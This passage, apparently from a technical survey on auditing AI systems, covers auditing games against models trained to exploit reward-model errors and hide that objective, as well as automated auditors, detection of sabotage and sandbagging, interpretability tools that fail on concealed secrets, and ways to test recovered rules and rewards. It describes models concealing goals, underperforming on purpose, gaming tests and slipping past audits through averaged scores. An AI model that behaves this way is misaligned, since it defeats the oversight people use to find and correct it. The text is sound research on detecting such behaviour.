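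The five held-out behaviours don't separate every pair of rules. According to Marks, the documents also said that AI systems exploit reward models' errors, so the model might have learned to act like the AI systems described in them rather than to do what reward models favour. Both rules predict the five behaviours. A document in which reward models favour something that AI systems avoid would distinguish the two rules.

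In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. The model also exploited the held-out errors when it was trained with direct preference optimisation, but models trained only to imitate high-scoring responses didn't generalise to those errors. The check is therefore worth making, because two models can learn from the same good examples and differ in whether a general objective drives their behaviour.

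### The four teams

Three of the blue teams received a representative sample of the training data as well as the model, and the fourth received no data. After a period of open investigation, the red team told them one of the 52 behaviours. Each team then had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to name errors in reward models as the cause and identify all 52 behaviours.

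The teams began with ordinary conversation and noticed oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. They asked the model to rate its own character, and its answer included a score of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening of its reply as a private note about what not to mention, and the model's continuation sometimes mentioned reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to see which concepts were active in the model.

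All three teams with access to the training data identified the hidden objective, while the team without it failed. Each successful team found the small set of documents about reward-model errors, then could read the list of errors or ask the model directly what it knew. In the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that not every team succeeded, even with tens of researcher-hours.

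Only one team was in that position, so the game can't show how much of its failure was due to the missing data. The winners succeeded by finding a text that stated the answer. Anthropic warn that real training data may contain no such text.

### Search, features and other roles

The fastest team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and examined the autoencoder features that activated. One of them responded to passages about reward-model errors. The researchers then typed the same sentence into a semantic search engine, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the documents about these errors equally well. The autoencoder result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the method can extract knowledge the model was concealing.

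The autoencoder did better when the audit started from the strange behaviour. Searching the data for the model's chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But some features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is much stronger evidence than finding the documents, because it connects the suspected objective to a particular action.

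The researchers also took the model out of the assistant role, since concealment training applied to the assistant's replies. They had it write the user's next message or describe the assistant in the third person. According to the replication's summary of the original results, the model revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of samples when writing as the user and 11.4% when describing the assistant. In a comment on the project, Marks reports that it also did so in 2.4% of samples from an empty prompt, which he attributes to the way the documents were added. Having the model write as the user was therefore no more revealing than giving it an empty prompt.

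In the replication, both techniques almost never worked after concealment training, with 100 trials each. If the true rate were 1.2%, 100 trials would produce no revelations about 30% of the time, so the result for the user's role means little. At a true rate of 11.4%, the chance would be about 5 in a million, so the third-person technique was less effective on the new model.

The replication also found one autoencoder feature that was active both on the planted documents and when the model exploited quite different errors, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. The researchers already knew the objective when they picked this feature from the 20 most active, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who did not know it.

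### Automated auditors

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic project from July 2025, gave the same game to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time. It often fixed on an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

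The extra attempts alone could explain much of that increase. Four independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time, although someone would still have to recognise the right answer. The researchers had also developed the agent on this same challenge, so its score may overstate its ability. Success again depended mainly on semantic search and interpretability tools.

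Summarizing and averaging audit results can also hide a saboteur. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's usual audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. A human auditor who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

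The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but averaging the scores hid them. For example, if 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 9 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average is 2.07, barely above an innocent model's 2. The benign models in this test also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

These sabotaging models were not trained to hide what they did. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained some of five models to underperform deliberately under certain conditions, and the blue team could not reliably identify them. Deliberate underperformance is harder to recognise than deleted files because a model that isn't sandbagging also gets questions wrong.

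### Success rates by tool

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) broadens the test from one objective in one model to 56 models, built from Llama 3.3 70B by combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them (demonstrations or documents describing the behaviour) and two strengths of concealment training. The behaviours included flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests and praise reserved for Anthropic researchers.

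An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool, submitting ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is lenient, since an agent that always listed ten common faults would sometimes succeed.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
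| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that somebody else began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that tries out many scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model improved the agent's results because the agent used the basic tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never tried it. Sheshadri's group call this the tool-to-agent gap: a tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's answer. In one case, the planted behaviour was writing code that only passes the known tests. An autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

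How a model was trained affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool. Text continuation with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, probably because it led them to reproduce something like their training documents. On models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger concealment training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The researchers had adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker concealment training, which may have improved the results on models with that training.

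Interpretability tools raised average success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly reduced it on models with stronger concealment training. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter scored 59% with this type of agent, barely more than the 58.0% for text continuation in the table. *AuditBench* also includes versions of its models based on the smaller Qwen 3. On these, *WaXup* (2026) improved self-reports by training the reporting model partly on weighted averages of models with known behaviours.

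### False confessions

Honesty steering did worse than no steering because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Fine-tuning a model to be honest is also risky because further training, even on ordinary conversations, can erase a planted behaviour while teaching the model to confess.

Suppose a model obeys a hidden instruction in 90 of 100 tests and always denies it. After honesty training, it confesses in 50 tests but obeys in only 10. At least 40 of the confessions are false, but a researcher who counted only confessions would call the method a success. An auditor therefore has to measure the behaviour again after the training. The auditor can also keep a copy of the model from before the training and test whether each confession is true of that copy.

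### Readers that miss the secret

One of the better interpretability tools in *AuditBench* was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. On one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it raised the agent's successes from 1 to 14 out of 16 runs. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the suspect model's own activations made it less effective.

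Researchers trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on different models and asked each oracle for the word.

| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| One hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
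| One hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The failure was specific to the word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

The information still reached the oracle, since a simple classifier could identify the word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance. Undoing training's changes to layers 18 to 23 also restored much of the probability of the correct answer. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a concept present in every training example, because such a concept never helps to distinguish one answer from another.

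An oracle trained on the original model avoids this blind spot, but all the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the word. A concept may therefore be present even if an oracle doesn't report it. An auditor who already suspects a concept can use a classifier to look for it.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can compare its predictions directly with the tuned model's. Kocher's group run both models on ordinary web text. At each position, they subtract the original model's logit for every possible next token from the tuned model's and record the tokens with the largest increases. They use the tokens recorded most often as clues to the hidden objective.

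Comparing a model's logits before and after fine-tuning can reveal changes too small to notice in conversation. If fine-tuning raises the logit for "cake" by 1.5 in a sentence about the weather, a probability of one in a million becomes about 4.5 in a million. The word would almost never appear in a sample, but its logit increase could be among the largest. The method needs only output logits, as do the log ratios used to infer a reward from a tuned model.

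On models with planted biases, a single pass produced tokens related to more than a third of the biases. These tokens are only leads, because a word like "cake" suggests a subject but doesn't show what the model does with it.

*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a 2026 contest in which auditors received two similar networks and had to decide which one had a hidden harmful behaviour. The two performed almost identically on harmless data. For image classifiers, auditors using methods that search for inputs designed to fool a network chose correctly every time, but they had hints from the red team. Few of these methods carried over to language models, where auditors needed a hint about the kind of input involved. Even a perfect score shows less than recovering a rule would, because guessing would be right half the time and the auditors didn't have to say what the behaviour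 was.

### Whether planted objectives are too easy to find

All these success rates come from behaviours that researchers added on purpose, usually in a short burst of narrow training. Such training may leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with the harmless habits described earlier, which they had matched for strength. Activation oracles identified the habit in the following share of cases:

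| How the model acquired the habit | Identified |
|---|---|
| All direct training methods, on average | 41.1% |
| Preference data blended into a normal stage of training | 10.8% |
| Copying the responses of a model with the habit | 16.3% |
| Copying a model that learned it from preference pairs | 5.6% |

The scores in the last two rows may be low because the copying model is never trained on the artificial documents or conversations used to plant the habit. It encounters the habit only among its teacher's ordinary responses. If natural objectives resemble these harder cases, many published success rates overstate how often audits would find them.

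More natural models aren't always harder to read, however. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated data into training, a common way to make it more realistic, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models and found, as they had with the Pando models, that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

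Both groups propose building better test models. Szablewski's group recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways, with the habit equally strong in each. Wang's group recommend checking that a test model still knows as much and writes as much as the original, and averaging its weights with the original's if it doesn't.

Auditing agents have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Before Claude 4's release, Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several tendencies in the model, including what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The same agent had found seven out of ten behaviours in tests where they were planted. Its detection rate on Claude 4 is unknown because nobody has a full list of the model's tendencies.

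## Testing a recovered rule

People who recover a rule outside a contest usually have no answer to check it against, but they can still test it, starting with the easiest checks. The rule first has to be exact enough for someone else to apply. Applying the digit solvers' summary to a few images, for instance, would have revealed the mistake in it.

### Agreement on fresh inputs

The examiner compares the rule with the network on inputs that were not used to find the rule, because a long enough search will always find some rule that fits the inputs it used. The tree search in the Pando experiments tried 200,000 random trees on ten examples. If the labels had been coin flips, about 195 of the trees would still have matched all ten. A rule with a long list of exceptions can also fit the examples by chance, which is why ARC's surprise accounting penalizes every detail.

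Agreement with the network also limits how accurate the rule can be. With two labels, let f be the share of inputs on which the rule disagrees with the network, e the share on which the network is wrong, and b the share on which both happen. Wherever both happen, the rule is right, so

rule's error = f + e − 2b

Since b lies between zero and the smaller of f and e, the error lies between |f − e| and f + e.

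For the digit contest, f was 3.8% and e was 4.4%. On 10,000 images, that means the rule disagrees with the network on 380 and the network is wrong on 440. If all 380 disagreements fall on the network's mistakes, the rule is wrong on 60 images, or 0.6%. If none do, the rule is wrong on 820, or 8.2%. If disagreements and mistakes were unrelated, about 17 images would have both, and the rule's error would be 7.9%.

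An examiner who can get a few true labels should use them on the disagreements. Suppose they check 50 of the 380 disagreements and find the rule right on 45. Then b is about 3.4%, and the estimated error is about 1.4%.

The calculation is valid only if f and e were measured on the same inputs, and the contest's two figures probably weren't. The apparent minimum of 0.6% therefore doesn't prove that the solvers' rule differed from Casper's.

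### What random inputs can miss

Suppose the rule and the network agree on all n random inputs. The highest disagreement rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 inputs, p is 0.3%. Getting p below 0.1% takes 2,995 inputs, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for false alarms by a text detector. The "rule of three" approximates p as 3/n, where n is the number of inputs. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this rule through medical research on complications that have not yet occurred.

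The formula assumes independent inputs and a sample size fixed in advance. A thousand rewordings of ten prompts provide far less evidence than a thousand separate prompts, and an examiner who stops testing when the results look good needs a different calculation.

A limit of 0.3% also doesn't rule out a trigger present in one input in a million. A thousand random inputs would miss it 99.9% of the time, and a 95% chance of hitting it at least once requires about 3 million inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n inputs almost always contains no cases of it, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

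Searching for inputs that change the label works better, as the contest with hidden triggers in a photo classifier showed, but it can also fail. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one search-based method often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs, and its estimate then falls to zero.

### Inputs that separate rival rules

An examiner with a rival explanation in mind can look for inputs on which the two disagree. In the example that Zhong and colleagues use to illustrate Pando, the planted rule is "low oversight, logging off, risk above 70", and the false explanation is "unauthorised user, complexity above 80, trust score below 50". Suppose each gives "yes" only when all three conditions hold. The example input satisfies all six, so it can't distinguish them. Changing one field at a time can:

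| Input | Planted rule | False explanation | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User now authorised | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Logging now on | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Two extra queries separate four hypotheses. Random inputs would be much less informative. If the fields were independent, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and two-valued fields split evenly, the planted rule would say "yes" to 7.5% of inputs and the false explanation to 5%. The two would agree on 88% of inputs, mostly because both say "no", even though they have no field in common. (The rules that Zhong's team actually trained were balanced, with 40% to 60% of answers "yes".)

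This kind of test eliminates only the rules somebody thought of. Two "yes" answers in the table would also fit a rule that ignores both fields. It therefore helps to change something every candidate treats as irrelevant, such as the length of the conversation. If the answer changes, all the candidates are wrong.

Rival rules sometimes agree on every ordinary input because no training example distinguished them. The examiner then needs inputs unlike the training data, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved. These inputs test what the network does, which may differ from what its designer intended. Testing a claim about the network's mechanism also requires interventions, such as causal scrubbing.

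### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing rewards number by number doesn't work, because shaping and scale change the numbers without changing the best behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both. It has two steps:

1. Adjust each reward to C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γM̄. Here M(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random destination, and M̄ is the average of M over all states.
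2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

An example environment has two rooms, A and B, and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The true reward is 1 when a move ends in B. The recovered reward adds potential-based shaping to the true reward, with a potential of 2 in B and 0 in A. A third reward is 1 when the agent switches rooms.

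| Move | True | Recovered | Switching | True, adjusted | Recovered, adjusted | Switching, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For the recovered reward, M is 1 in room A and −1 in room B, and M̄ is 0. The reward for moving from A to B becomes 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 0.5. Before adjustment, the recovered reward has a correlation of only 0.71 with the true one. After adjustment, the two are identical, so the distance between them is 0. The switching reward is at a distance of 0.71 from both.

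EPIC still separates some equivalent rewards, such as the earlier pair in which one reward gives 10 and 0 for two equally likely outcomes and the other gives 0 and 10. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also remove this difference, using the environment's actual probabilities. One version averages each reward over the possible next states, uses the value of a fixed policy to cancel shaping, rescales the results to the same size and measures the distance between them.

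A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower limits on the worst loss from optimising the wrong reward. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with that kind of loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

STARC's extra tolerance is a drawback if the odds may change, because pairs like the one above then stop being equivalent. Its estimates are also noisy in large environments. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have been at 0, and 1.38 for a random reward. The shaped copy was correctly placed closer than the random reward, but an examiner who saw only the 0.90 would have rejected a correct answer.

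Outside experiments, there is no true reward to measure against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards recovered by different methods or from different data, since rewards that agree are more likely to be correct. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share an assumption, such as that the agent is nearly optimal.

### Why correlation on ordinary samples can mislead

All these scores depend on which moves the examiner includes. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward called Mirage. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

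| Moves used for the comparison | EPIC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| An expert's | 0.00005 |
| A random agent's | 0.017 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 |

The expert never goes near the spot and the random agent seldom does, but an agent trained on Mirage seeks it out because Mirage gives the highest reward there. That agent scored −30.4 on the true reward, while an agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

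The same thing happens without a deliberate trap. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied four realistic settings, including traffic control and RLHF. In traffic, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as cars drive normally. In all four settings, optimising the stand-in broke its correlation with the true reward and produced a policy that earned less true reward than the ordinary policy used for comparison. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly finds that reward models with about the same accuracy can produce policies that differ considerably in quality.

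Checking the highest-scoring cases separately helps somewhat. Beigi and colleagues found that 89% to 93% of the responses in the top tenth by the true reward were also in the top tenth by the recovered reward. But these responses were sampled, and further training could lead to others that neither model had produced.

Including every conceivable move can also distort the comparison. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are unreliable. On a 10-by-10 grid there are at least 10,000 combinations of start and destination, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes a distance designed for samples that include only some of the possible moves. A mixture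 of competent and random behaviour, as in the Mirage test, is a sensible default.

### Retraining on the recovered reward

Training a new agent on the recovered reward tests that reward in the states an optimiser would reach. In Gleave's maze, one IRL method produced a reward and a policy together. That policy scored −5.4, nearly as good as a policy trained on the true reward. A new agent trained from scratch on the recovered reward scored −27.3, because the reward was adequate only for the moves that the original policy made.

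A poor result can also mean that training failed. As a control, the examiner can train another agent in the same setup on a reward known to work.

An agent retrained on a recovered reward can behave well even if the reward is wrong, so a good result proves less than a bad one. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a small grid. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best route, so retraining would make them look equivalent, although the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the best routes differ, because under Cliff it is better to accept a penalty of 1 than to risk a drop with a penalty of 4. Retraining is therefore more informative in several environments, chosen so that rival rewards lead to different behaviour.

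Beigi and colleagues repeated their retraining test on language models with five known rewards. The retrained models won between 45.8% and 49.2% of comparisons with the tuned models, where 50% would mean a judge couldn't tell them apart. As before, such a close match doesn't prove that the recovered reward is the true one.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives further evidence that good behaviour doesn't show which reward produced it. Language models wrote reward code for simulated robots and revised it over five rounds. The trained policies improved, but the rewards came no closer to the benchmarks' own rewards. On ten manipulation tasks, the EPIC distance between the written and benchmark rewards fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Across tasks, the correlation between this distance and performance was between -0.08 and 0.08.

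Large distances still matter. Most of the rewards on those tasks were 0.2 to 0.3 from the supplied ones, whereas random rewards were 0.65 away. In Gleave's maze, where the distances covered a wider range, agents trained on learned rewards within 0.07 of the truth performed at a near-expert level, and those trained on rewards more than 0.5 away performed poorly.

### Baselines and leaks

A score means little unless it is compared with the scores of simpler methods on the same task. For the unbalanced rule in the table of separating inputs, always answering "no" would be right 92.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the false explanation. Two other simple baselines are copying the label of the most similar known example and searching at random for a short rule. Zhong and colleagues ran both on the same ten examples that the inspection tools received. Their bound on white-box gains implies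 that a tool can't help an ideal examiner if the examples and the model's explanations already determine the answer.

Inspection methods also need a correction for the number of tests run. At the usual 5% level, a hundred tests of unrelated quantities will produce about five "significant" results by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because the researchers had run many tests without this correction.

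*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on an untrained language model with random weights. A simple predictor trained on the model's activations could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. Running the same analysis on a randomised copy of a trained network, as with the state machines, shows how much of the result comes from training.

Leaks, such as Casper's hint image or Goldstein's view of the secret program, are harder to measure. An organiser can give the hint to people who don't have the network and see how much of the rule they can work out. An examiner can write down the rule and its predictions before seeing the answer, and have someone else score them.

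### Common failures

| Failure | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The rule fits only the inputs used to find it | Agreement drops on fresh inputs |
| One label is much more common | Always giving that label scores about as well |
| The rule reproduces the network's mistakes | True labels for a sample of the network's errors go against the rule |
| The rule omits a rare trigger | A search for label-changing inputs finds some that the rule doesn't predict |
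| The rule names the wrong fields | Changing a field that should flip the answer leaves it the same |
| The reward is right only where the agent usually goes | Its distance from the true reward jumps when the sample includes other behaviour |
| A different reward produces the same behaviour | The retrained agent and the original diverge in a changed environment |
| Retraining itself failed | An agent trained on a known good reward does badly too |
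| The method finds patterns in anything | A network with random weights gives a similar result |
| The answer leaked | People with the hint but no network find the same rule |
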